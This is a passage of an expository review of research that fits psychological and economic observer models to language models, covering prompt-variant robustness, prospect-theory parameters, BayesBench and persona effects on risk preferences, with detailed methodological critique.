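de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, varied the prompts systematically. They combined three paraphrases of the instructions with ten data formats, which differed in things like punctuation and spacing, to get 30 prompt variants. They then gave five classic psychology tasks to six open language models from 2024, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families.

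The scores varied most on two tests of executive function, the set of abilities that includes ignoring distractions and switching between rules. In one, the flanker task, the language model must respond only to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB. In the other, it must use feedback to work out a rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. Scores hardly varied when the language models repeated a list of digits, because nearly all the answers were correct.

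de Langis and colleagues also checked whether rankings held up. They took pairs of language models in which one beat the other by some margin under one prompt variant, and computed how often the loser won by at least the same margin under another. For a margin of 10 percentage points, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B swapped places with a probability of 0.16.

Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since each prompt variant had only 32 flanker items and a 10-point lead is little more than three items. The language models were also close to guessing on the hard flanker items, with accuracy of around 40% to 60%. Still, a researcher using only one prompt variant could easily have reported the wrong ranking. The study measured accuracy and the probability of the correct answer but fitted no observer model, so it can't show whether a fitted parameter would have been more stable than these measures.

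### Reasoning models give steadier answers

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, looked at both answers and fitted parameters. They tested 20 language models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared them with 360 people in the United States. The experiment used three pairs of options:

- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
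- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4

The study varied the order of the two options and whether the payoffs were gains or losses. The prompts asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. They also either stated the odds or replaced them with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. These variations produced 324 questions, and each language model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1.

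To measure consistency, they took the difference between the highest and lowest probability of choosing an option across presentations, averaged it over questions and subtracted the average from 1. For example, if a language model chooses an option 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second, its order consistency for that question is 0.7. For framing, they counted an observer as consistent if it preferred an option as a gain and avoided the same option as a loss.

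The language models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost unaffected by the order of the options and only slightly affected by framing. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were sensitive to order, framing and the type of explanation. Order and framing affected human choices much less than they affected the conversational models' choices.

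The reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal agent that always does so, compared with below 0.5 for the conversational models. This probably explains much of the reasoning models' steadiness. An 80% chance of $5,000 has an expected payoff of $4,000 wherever it appears in the prompt, so its position shouldn't affect the choice of a language model that calculates the payoff.

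Comparisons within families of open language models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. But there were exceptions. Asking for an explanation changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices much as it changed those of the conversational models, and asking for a mathematical explanation had a significant effect on Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think.

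Replacing the odds with a history affected every language model. The change was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models. But a history also changes the problem. In the first pair, the expected payoffs differ by 36 cents, while one extra win in a history of 20 raises that option's average payoff by about $5. The option with the higher average in the history may therefore have the lower expected payoff.

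In a separate test of wording, Ge and colleagues began the prompt with "You will be provided with", "Here are" or "Please consider", using four reasoning and four conversational models. Correlations averaged 0.91 between reasoning models (range 0.82 to 0.99) and 0.31 between a reasoning and a conversational model. The gap between the groups therefore persisted across wordings. But these correlations compare language models with one another, so they don't show how much any one of them changed, and Ge and colleagues did not report separate parameters for each wording.

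### Steady answers can come with uncertain parameters

Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory with four parameters. One is risk preference, where 1 is neutral and lower values are cautious. Another is probability weighting, where 1 means no distortion. The other two measure decisiveness, one for gains and one for losses. Decisiveness is how reliably the observer chooses the option it values more. When it is near 0, the observer chooses almost at random, and when it is very high, the observer almost always chooses the option it values more. The software restricted every parameter to values between 0.01 and 1,000.

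| Observer | Risk preference, stated odds | Risk preference, history | Decisiveness in gains and losses, stated odds | Decisiveness in gains and losses, history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1,000 and 802 | 460 and 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 832 and 711 | 1,000 and 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.98 | 815 and 857 | 147 and 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 221 and 244 | 4.8 and 23 |
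| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.83 | 181 and 149 | 11 and 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.57 | 27 and 42 | 2.6 and 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 1.53 | 205 and 0.01 | 0.01 and 39 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.98 | 96 and 0.01 | 7 and 7 |

The first three rows are the reasoning models, and their risk preferences seem to move from slightly cautious to neutral. The results for GPT-5.1 suggest this may not be a real change. Its estimate with stated odds is 0.87, but the appendix gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which doesn't contain the estimate. The estimate describes a mildly cautious observer, and the interval describes one fond of risk. Yet with the probability weighting that goes with each (0.81 for the first and about 1.16 for the second), both observers would favour the option with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs, for gains and for losses, as would an observer with a value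 of 1 for both parameters.

The answers can't distinguish these observers because there are so few different questions. The equation doesn't include the order of the options or the type of explanation, so four parameters have to be fitted to just six distinct questions with stated odds, three about gains and three about losses. The histories provide 48 questions with more varied payoffs, and GPT-5.1's interval for risk preference narrows to between 0.99 and 1.03, so it may have been risk-neutral when the odds were stated too.

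Some of the intervals are also too narrow to believe. For DeepSeek-R1 with stated odds, the interval for decisiveness in gains runs from 832 to 832. When an observer nearly always makes the same choice, a decisiveness of 700 predicts almost the same answers as one of 900, so the software probably stayed at its starting value each time it repeated the fit.

GPT-4.1's decisiveness changes far more. With stated odds, it looks decisive about gains and random about losses, and with histories this pattern reverses. An order effect that the equation leaves out might explain the reversal. If a language model always picked the first option, it would choose each option half the time across both orders. Its fitted decisiveness would then be near 0, and it would look random even though its choices were completely predictable. Ge and colleagues found that all the language models made fairly consistent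 choices when they saw exactly the same prompt again, which fits this explanation better than true randomness.

The best-fitting model was more stable than the fitted parameters. Ge and colleagues also fitted an observer model based on regret, which compares the payoffs of the two options directly. It fitted worse than prospect theory for people and for all seven language models in the table, both with stated odds and with histories.

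### Why loss aversion and decisiveness can't be separated

The usual version of prospect theory has a single decisiveness and a loss aversion parameter. Ge and colleagues chose the version with two decisiveness parameters because these don't work well together in choices that involve only losses. The probability of choosing option A depends on this quantity:

decisiveness × (value of A − value of B)

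If both options are losses, loss aversion multiplies both values, so the quantity becomes:

decisiveness × loss aversion × (value of A before loss aversion − value of B before loss aversion)

The predicted answers depend only on the product of decisiveness and loss aversion. A decisiveness of 2 with a loss aversion of 3 predicts exactly the same answers as a decisiveness of 6 with a loss aversion of 1, so more data of the same kind won't show which pair is right.

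A researcher can estimate decisiveness separately from questions about gains, then divide the product of decisiveness and loss aversion by that estimate to get the loss aversion. This works only if the observer is equally decisive about gains and losses. If it is more decisive about losses, the difference will appear as loss aversion in the fit. Testing whether losses outweigh gains requires options that mix the two, such as an even chance of winning $30 or losing $21, and none of Ge and colleagues' three pairs contains such an option.

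They also fitted the usual version, and the human results with stated odds show how much the choice of version can matter. In the version with two decisiveness parameters, people have a risk preference of 0.87, a probability weighting of 0.79 and almost no decisiveness about losses. In the usual version, they have a risk preference of 0.04, a probability weighting of 0.13 and a loss aversion of 66. Both fits have a mean squared error of 0.004, but the first describes people who are slightly cautious and choose almost at random between losses, while the second describes people who are extremely cautious and extremely averse to losses.

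In this experiment, the two versions are the same observer model with different labels, apart from the limits on the parameters. Every question involves only gains or only losses, so decisiveness in losses equals decisiveness times loss aversion. Both versions were fitted to the same people's answers, so large differences between the fits must come from the limits, from several almost equally good solutions, or from a search that stopped too early.

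Fixing a parameter can have an even larger effect. When Ge and colleagues set decisiveness to 1 and fitted only the other parameters of the usual version, DeepSeek-R1's risk preference with stated odds rose from 0.79 to 391. They advise readers to rely on broad qualitative comparisons rather than exact estimates, which seems right.

### Three series of lotteries

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used mixed options, so they could estimate loss aversion more directly. They took 35 lotteries from an experiment that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen ran in Vietnam and published in 2010. Each lottery offers a safer option, K, and a riskier one, U.

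| Series | Lotteries | Option K | Option U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 30% chance of $40, otherwise $10 | 10% chance of $68 to $1,700, otherwise $5 |
| 2 | 14 | 90% chance of $40, otherwise $30 | 70% chance of $54 to $130, otherwise $5 |
| 3 | 7 | Even chance of winning $1 to $25 or losing $4 to $8 | Even chance of winning $30 or losing $11 to $21 |

U becomes more attractive as each series goes on, so the point at which an observer switches to U indicates its preferences. In the first lottery of Series 3, K wins $25 or loses $4 and U wins $30 or loses $21. An observer with a neutral risk preference chooses U only if its loss aversion is below about 0.3. By the seventh lottery, K wins $1 or loses $8 and U wins $30 or loses $11, so the same observer chooses U if its loss aversion is below about 9.7.

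Wang and colleagues tested seven language models from 2024 and 2025 at a temperature of 0.7 and collected 256 answers to each lottery, or 8,960 per condition. They told the five open models not to reason. They let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but did not allow them to calculate expected values, the method that probably kept Ge and colleagues' reasoning models stable.

A fit counted as reliable only if its average error in the predicted probability of choosing K was at most 0.20 and its McFadden pseudo-R² was at least 0.10. The pseudo-R² is 0 when the observer model does no better than giving each option a 50% chance every time, and 1 when it predicts every choice with certainty.

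| Observer | Risk preference | Loss aversion | Probability weighting | Average error | Pseudo-R² | Reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 | Yes |
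| GPT-5 Mini | 0.447 | 4.000 | 2.888 | 0.115 | 0.206 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 1.499 | 0.814 | 0.134 | 0.225 | Yes |
| People (Tanaka) | 0.670 | 2.630 | 0.685 | – | – | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger language models fit prospect theory better. The table only weakly supports this, since Qwen2.5-14B fails both conditions and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B meets them. The conditions are also fairly lenient. If a language model chose its preferred option 70% of the time in every lottery, and the observer model predicted that probability exactly, the pseudo-R² would be about 0.12.

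### Estimates at the edge of the allowed range

Three of the seven loss aversion estimates are exactly 0.010 or 4.000. Wang and colleagues call the two values of 0.010 boundary values. GPT-5 Mini's 4.000 is almost certainly one too, because 4.000 recurs in the appendix as the upper end of confidence intervals for both loss aversion and probability weighting. It should therefore be read as "4 or more". With an upper limit of 4, the observer model also can't properly describe an observer that still prefers K in the sixth lottery of Series 3, which requires a loss aversion of nearly 5.

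An estimate of 0.010 would mean that a loss of $100 matters as much as a gain of about $1 or less. A simpler explanation is that the language model chose U very often in Series 3, and the software lowered the loss aversion estimate as far as it could to match. The safer option was always labelled K, so a language model that tended to choose the letter U would look indifferent to losses. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the lotteries, but this can't remove the effect of a preference for a label.

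The risk preferences look more consistent, at 0.43 to 0.60, but they may partly measure noise. Wang and colleagues' choice rule has no decisiveness parameter, which amounts to fixing it at 1. In the sixth lottery of Series 2, the expected payoffs are $39 for K and $47 for U. An observer who has a risk preference of 1 and doesn't distort probabilities would choose K only 0.03% of the time. With a risk preference of 0.5, the observer values the two options almost equally and chooses K 48% of the time. If a language model is neutral about risk but makes noisy choices, the fit can account for the noise only by lowering the risk preference, which makes the language model look cautious.

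### Replacing numbers with words

Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical odds with phrases such as "highly likely". To find out how each language model interpreted a phrase, they had it choose between a numerical chance of winning $100 and a chance described by the phrase. They raised the numerical chance from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points and looked for the percentage at which the model chose each option half of the time.

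This method measures willingness to bet as well as the meaning of a phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices implied a value of 3.64% for "possible", whereas people put it at about 60%. The model may have favoured known odds over vague ones, as people often do. An earlier set of phrases had worked even less well, and Qwen2.5-7B chose a 15% chance over one described as "extremely certain".

Next, they chose a pair of phrases for each pair of odds and rescaled the two values so that they added up to 100%. The table shows the results of this calculation for the phrases in the appendix.

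| Language model | Phrase for 10% | Rescaled value | Phrase for 30% | Rescaled value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | very unlikely | 26% | likely | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | highly unlikely | 22% | very unlikely | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | somewhat likely | 12% | uncertain | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | very unlikely | 11% | somewhat unlikely | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | somewhat likely | 32% | somewhat unlikely | 29% |

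The phrases for 30% come close to the original odds, but only two of the phrases for 10% do. The mismatch is largest for Qwen2.5-32B. If the appendix lists its phrases correctly, the 10% chance in Series 1 became a 32% chance, slightly higher than the chance that replaced 30%. Series 1 is supposed to pair the larger prize with the smaller chance, but for this model it no longer did. At the lowest prize of $68, the expected payoff of U rose from about $11 to $25, compared with $19 for K.

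Wang and colleagues used the rescaled values when they fitted the new answers, so the fit accounts for the changed odds. But it assumes that each phrase has the same value for the language model in a pair as it does alone. For Qwen2.5-32B, the values of "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" add to 144% before rescaling, and no one knows how a language model handles such a contradiction.

### How the fits changed

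In Round 1, phrases replaced the odds of option K in Series 1 and 2, and in Round 2 they did so in all three series. In Round 3, they replaced only the odds of option U, and in Round 4 they replaced the odds of both options. The appendix reports results for the five open language models. The table gives the loss aversion in each of the four rounds and whether the fit met the two conditions for reliability.

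| Language model | Numbers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01, no | 0.01, no | 0.01, no | 0.01, no | 0.01, yes |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57, yes | 0.01, no | 0.01, yes | 2.26, no | 0.27, yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01, yes | 4.00, no | 4.00, no | 4.00, no | 4.00, no |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91, no | 1.92, no | 2.85, no | 2.19, yes | 2.53, yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21, yes | 1.34, yes | 0.95, yes | 2.01, no | 1.82, no |

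For Qwen2.5-32B, loss aversion varied between 0.95 and 2.01, so losses counted slightly less than gains in one round and about twice as much in another. The 95% confidence intervals for these two estimates are far apart, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-32B's risk preference varied much less, from 0.56 to 0.65. Its probability weighting fell from 0.87 to as low as 0.61, while Qwen2.5-14B's nearly doubled, from 0.90 to 1.74.

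Round 1 left the text of the Series 3 lotteries unchanged. These are the only lotteries that involve losses, yet Mistral-7B's estimated loss aversion fell from 0.57 to the lower limit. One possible reason is that the prompts included some of the model's earlier choices, so the phrases in the other series could have influenced its answers in Series 3. Another is that the fit estimates all the parameters together, so a change in risk preference can alter the estimate of loss aversion even if the answers to the loss questions stay the same. For Qwen2.5-7B, estimated loss aversion went from one limit to the other in Round 1, but the confidence interval covered the whole range from 0.01 to 4, so those lotteries gave almost no information about it.

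The verdict on prospect theory itself was no more stable, changing for four of the five language models between the original numbers and Round 4. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B went from unreliable to reliable, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B went the other way. Some verdicts were close, such as Mistral-7B's failure in Round 1 with an average error of 0.202. Wang and colleagues fitted no rival to prospect theory, so these are not changes in which model fits best. But a researcher who had tested only one version of the lotteries might have reached the opposite conclusion about whether to use prospect theory.

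None of the five language models provides a clean test of whether parameters stay the same when words replace numbers. Qwen2.5-32B had the best original fit, but its phrases changed the odds the most. Qwen2.5-14B's phrases preserved the odds well, but its original fit was unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B comes closest, with suitable phrases and an acceptable original fit. Prospect theory explained almost none of its choices when phrases were used (pseudo-R² between 0 and 0.03), but its loss aversion was already at the limit in the original fit. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that estimates from one format hold in another. It is weaker evidence that equivalent wordings produce different parameters, because many of the wordings weren't equivalent.

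### A parameter that hardly moved

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, report much greater stability for a simpler observer model. They asked language models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum later. For a delay of one month, the larger sum ranged from $100.10 to $105 in steps of 10 cents. They repeated each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the repeats.

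Fish and colleagues' observer model has one parameter, an annual interest rate. An observer with a rate of 5% takes the later sum if it returns more than 5% a year and otherwise takes the $100. They tried every rate from 0% to 20% in steps of 0.1 percentage points and kept the rate that best matched the language model's choices.

To test robustness, they added a sentence with the user's name and repeated the experiment with 36 names. They tested six language models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Differences between the language models accounted for 97.9% of the variance in the fitted rate, and differences between names accounted for 0.31%, which was not statistically significant. (The paper gives the delay in this test as one month in one place and one year in another.)

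A share of variance depends on how much the language models differ from one another, so it is easier to interpret when converted into interest rates. In the main experiment, the fitted rates of these six models ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 Mini to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. If the models differed about as much in the test with names, a model's fitted rate, which is a parameter rather than a score, typically varied by only a third of a percentage point from one name to another.

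The design made stability easier to achieve. There was only one parameter to fit, the amounts lay on both sides of the point where a typical observer would switch, and swapping the options cancelled much of any preference for the first one. The names were also an irrelevant detail, since a name gives no reason to prefer money now or later. Keeping the same rate across names is less demanding than keeping it when the question is reworded or the amounts are presented differently.

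Changing the delay had a clearer effect on at least one language model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was more impatient over one month than over longer periods, although the same interest rate should apply to all of them. Fish and colleagues score how well a rate matches the choices, with a maximum of 1. A single rate for all delays scored 0.84 on Gemini's choices, while separate rates for each delay scored at least 0.89. They suggest the model may have been allowing for the inconvenience of waiting at all, which would matter more when the only reward is a month's interest.

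## When instructions or personas change the fitted strategy, is that an error?

A shift in a fitted parameter is an error only if the new prompt gave the language model no reason to behave differently. "Estimate the marker's position" and "Where is the marker?" are two wordings of the same question, so a prior weight of 0.1 under one and 0.4 under the other would be an error in the language model or the measurement. If the prompt adds that the picture is blurry, a higher prior weight may be the right response, and an unchanged weight may be the error.

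### Phrasing and purpose

Kunievsky and Evans (2025) make this distinction measurable in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*. They say a language model has a world model if prompts with the same purpose produce the same distribution of answers and prompts with different purposes produce different distributions. The "sufficient" version adds an evaluator, who decides which prompts share a purpose and what value each answer has, so that "three" and "3" count as the same answer. Neither version requires accuracy, so a language model with outdated economic data passes if it gives the same outdated figure however the user asks.

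They split the variance of numerical answers into three parts:

total variance = variance from purpose + variance from phrasing + variance left over

Suppose answers average 10 for one purpose and 20 for another, which gives a variance of 25. Each purpose has two phrasings, with averages 1 above and 1 below the purpose's average, which adds 1. Repeated answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 2, which adds 4. Purpose accounts for 25/30 of the variance, or 83%, phrasing for 3%, and variation between repeated answers for 13%.

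The experiment used 15 everyday estimation tasks, such as judging how many trucks a move requires. Each task had three purposes (moving 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes, for example), each phrased in 50 ways. Kunievsky and Evans sampled 50 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1, or 7,500 per task. To get the phrasings, they had GPT-4o mini translate each question through two other languages and back into English, and check that the meaning had not changed. From 500 paraphrases, they kept the 50 that differed most from one another.

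They tested three Llama and two Gemma models. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Language model | Purpose | Phrasing | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal income tax | Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 2% | 39% |
| Federal income tax | Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 0.3% | 6% |
| Trucks for a move | Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| Trucks for a move | Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| Travel time to Sydney | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
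| Travel time to Sydney | Gemma 3 27B | 1% | 38% | 61% |

The largest language model generally had the highest purpose share, but not in every task, and larger models were also slightly more sensitive to phrasing. In the truck task, phrasing accounted for only 5% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's answers, but the number of boxes accounted for even less. Kunievsky and Evans therefore also report purpose as a share of purpose and phrasing combined. In this task, that share is 33% for Llama 3.1 8B and 97% for Llama 3.3 70B.

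Some of the 5% is probably chance. Averages of 50 widely scattered answers would differ a little even if phrasing had no effect, and this alone would produce a phrasing share of about 2%. The purpose share also depends on how far apart the researchers set the purposes. In the tax task, it would be much lower if the incomes were $50,000 and $51,000 instead of ranging from $30,000 to $100,000. Picking the most dissimilar paraphrases also favours any whose meaning changed in translation, and the only check for such changes was GPT-4o mini.

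This distinction needs refining for fitted parameters, because a different number of boxes counts as a change of purpose in this framework but would be a new stimulus in an observer experiment. A new stimulus should change the answer without changing the parameters.

| Change | The answer should | The prior weight should |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reword the question | Stay the same | Stay the same |
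| Move the marker from 0.8 to 0.3 | Change | Stay the same |
| Blur the picture of the marker | Move towards the prior mean | Rise |

### BayesBench: the prompt as a treatment

BayesBench (Ma and colleagues, December 2025) tests the last row of this table. Its marker, line-pair and maze tasks come as text, an image or both. The text versions show the lines and the marker with keyboard characters and describe the maze path in words. The duration task uses conversations from recorded meetings, presented only as text.

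Each task has three sessions, with short, medium and long stimuli drawn uniformly from overlapping ranges. Some of the manipulations below change the system prompt or the replayed history, while the temperature stays at 0.7. Ma and colleagues discarded answers in the wrong format. They also collected some human answers through a website for comparison.

After the basic experiment, they changed one thing at a time. Five of the changes count towards what they call the Bayesian Consistency Score:

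| Manipulation | What Ma and colleagues changed | Why the prior weight should rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal steering | The system prompt calls the data noisy and asks for Bayesian behaviour | The stimulus is less trustworthy |
| Numerical steering | The system prompt calls the data noisy and gives the range of ten earlier values | The prior is sharper |
| Constant noise | Every image is blurred | The stimulus is less precise |
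| Gradual noise | The blur increases over the trials | The stimulus is less precise |
| Longer history | Each call contains 20 earlier trials | The prior is sharper |

They also tried a misleading range, a history of only three trials and a reversed order of stimuli, none of which enters the score.

For each of the five changed conditions, they fit the static Bayesian observer to that condition and to the basic one, then compare the prior weights. A language model gets +1 if the weight rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. It gets 0 instead if the new weight is above 0.9, because the model is then almost ignoring the stimulus. For the two noise conditions, they use the model's answers to images alone, since only the images change. For the other three, they use its answers to text and image together. With three tasks, the total runs from −15 to 15.

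The table shows the scores by task and their sums. They aren't whole numbers, presumably because they are averages over resampled data.

| Language model | Line ratio | Marker | Maze | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
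| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

More accurate language models tended to score higher. Ma and colleagues convert the total score to a scale from 0 to 1 and average it with measures of accuracy and of how efficiently the language model combines text with images. Llama-4 Maverick has the highest overall result. Lower efficiency reduces GPT-5 Mini's overall result. In the maze task, its error was about 20 times larger with images than with text. An ideal weighted average would therefore give the image a weight of well under 1%, but the image still influenced its answers.

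A prompt change also affected which kind of observer fitted best. Giving a range of past values in the system prompt sharply reduced the evidence for an observer that updates its expectation from trial to trial. This seems sensible, since an observer given the range has less to infer from recent trials. Errors increased when the range was misleading.

### Does a higher prior weight mean Bayesian behaviour?

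The verbal steering prompt includes the sentence "You should behave like a Bayesian observer". A language model trained on text about Bayesian statistics may have learned that this means leaning towards the average. A higher prior weight then shows that the model can follow the instruction, which is a real ability, but not that it weighs evidence this way without being told to. Ma and colleagues are interested in behaviour that emerges without instruction, so this manipulation is an odd choice. It contributes up to 3 of the 15 points.

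Both steering prompts also include a warning that the data are noisy, although the drawings and images in these conditions are as clear as before. A language model that can locate the marker exactly has good reason to disregard the warning. If its prior weight then falls slightly by chance, the model loses a point.

Ma and colleagues give one example of each steering prompt and describe no paraphrases, so we can't separate the effect of an instruction's content from the effect of its wording. Suppose an instruction raises the prior weight by 0.06 on average across all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.07. About one wording in five would then lower the prior weight, and a researcher who picked one of these would record −1. With ten wordings, the standard error of the average effect would be about 0.02, and the rise would be clear. It would also help to add a harmless sentence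 of similar length in some conditions and an instruction to trust only the current stimulus in others.

The blur conditions avoid these problems because the words in the prompt stay the same. In the line-ratio task, when the image was blurred, many of the language models gave it less weight relative to the text. This is better evidence of sensitivity to uncertainty than the steering prompts can provide.

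Counting an unchanged weight as a success matters most for accurate language models. If a language model reads every stimulus correctly, its prior weight is 0 and can't fall. It could ignore all five manipulations in all three tasks and still score 15. Real fits rarely return exactly 0, but a weight that starts close to the lower limit has more room to rise than to fall. This may have helped GPT-5 Mini, although the published scores don't show by how much. Ma and colleagues designed the score to remain informative when accuracy is nearly perfect, which makes this property awkward.

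Chance also affects the totals more than the scale suggests. If every change were a coin flip, the totals would average 0 with a standard deviation of 3.9. But the changes within a task aren't independent, because several share a baseline. If that baseline is too low by chance, they all look like rises. If we allow for this and assume that all fits are equally noisy, the standard deviation is about 4.8. GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick are more than two standard deviations above 0, and the other seven are within one and a half. All nine totals are positive, which would rarely happen with coin flips, but I wouldn't read much into the ranking below the top two. On the converted scale, a language model whose prior weights moved at random would still score about 0.5.

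Ma and colleagues use only the direction of the change because the right size depends on how well each language model perceives the stimuli, and an accurate model may need only a small adjustment. This is reasonable, but even an ideal observer would hardly change in response to the longer history. Suppose the usual history has 10 trials and the observer knows how much the stimuli vary but has to estimate their mean. Going from 10 trials to 20 reduces its uncertainty about the next stimulus by less than 5%, and a prior weight of 0.20 rises to about 0.21. The noise in the fit could easily be larger than this increase.

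They defend the method mainly by arguing that a complicated rule of thumb might fit one unchanging condition better than a Bayesian observer does, so changing the conditions is more revealing. This is a good reply to the problem that a fixed straight line and a static Bayesian observer give identical answers. An observer that always shrinks its estimates by a fifth would still shrink them by a fifth when the image is blurred, so a rise in the prior weight rules it out. But the rise doesn't rule out an observer that follows the crude rule "if the picture is blurry, answer nearer the middle".

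The size of the change could distinguish the two. If an observer starts with a prior weight of 0.20 and each step of blur halves the precision of the stimulus, the weight should rise to 0.33, then 0.50, then 0.67. A researcher could estimate the precision separately, for example from how often the language model correctly identifies which of two blurred markers is further to the right.

Ma and colleagues describe their analysis as behavioural and say that explaining the mechanism would need further work. They note that their stimuli cover a limited range, that longer sequences might produce effects they missed, and that other manipulations might reveal different behaviour. They also list unannounced updates to a language model as a limitation. Such an update would look like an effect of whatever the researcher changed that day.

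### Personas and fitted risk preferences

Theory at least predicts the direction of the change under blur, but it is often unclear what the right parameter would be under a persona. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier research in which personality prompts, demographic details and role-play shifted risk preferences. It also mentions the interpretation that prompts can bring out decision-making patterns already latent in language models.

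*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The published paper covers several language models and finds that most are risk-neutral without a persona. An earlier version gives detailed results for two models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo.

Hartley and colleagues described a gamble and asked for the smallest sum the language model would accept instead or, for losses, the most it would give up to avoid the gamble. Without a persona, GPT-4o nearly always named the expected payoff. For a 5% chance of $100, its typical answer was $5, while the typical person in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment said $14. The personas were lists of adjectives, graded from "extremely" low to "extremely" high on one trait. Hartley and colleagues then fitted prospect theory to the answers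 and correlated each parameter with the level of the trait.

| Parameter | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk preference for gains | 0.63 | −0.25 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity to larger losses | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Loss aversion | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.46 | −0.68 | 0.37 |

Openness, which covers traits such as curiosity and imagination, had the strongest link with risk preference. Hartley and colleagues point out that it also strongly predicts risk-taking in people, and conclude that GPT-4o generalises from personality to risk much as people do.

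The adjectives suggest another explanation, because the list for low openness includes "unintelligent" and "unanalytical", and the list for high openness includes "intelligent" and "analytical". GPT-4o calculated the expected payoff by default. An extremely unintelligent persona might do this badly, and the fit would have to express the bad calculation as a risk preference. When GPT-4o stood to gain, the cautious personas moved it away from risk neutrality but no persona made it risk-seeking, which fits this explanation. Repeating the experiment without the adjectives about intelligence would be an easy check.

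GPT-4-Turbo responded in the opposite direction, with risk preference falling as openness rose. Within the three higher levels of openness and within the two lower ones, the pattern was close to the human one. The reversal came between the two groups, where the prompt switches to opposite adjectives, such as from "socially conservative" to "socially progressive". So part of what looks like an effect of personality depends on which words describe it. Here too the researchers would need several descriptions of the same character.

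### When answers change but parameters don't

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, got a different result with demographic personas. They used 400 short biographies, split equally between men and women and spread evenly over four age groups from 20 to 60. Two small open language models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, classified each person's attitude to risk, decided how much of $10 that person would invest in shares, and chose between gambles and sure sums in the person's place.

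| Measure | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified as risk-loving | 44% | 4% | 66% | 4.5% |
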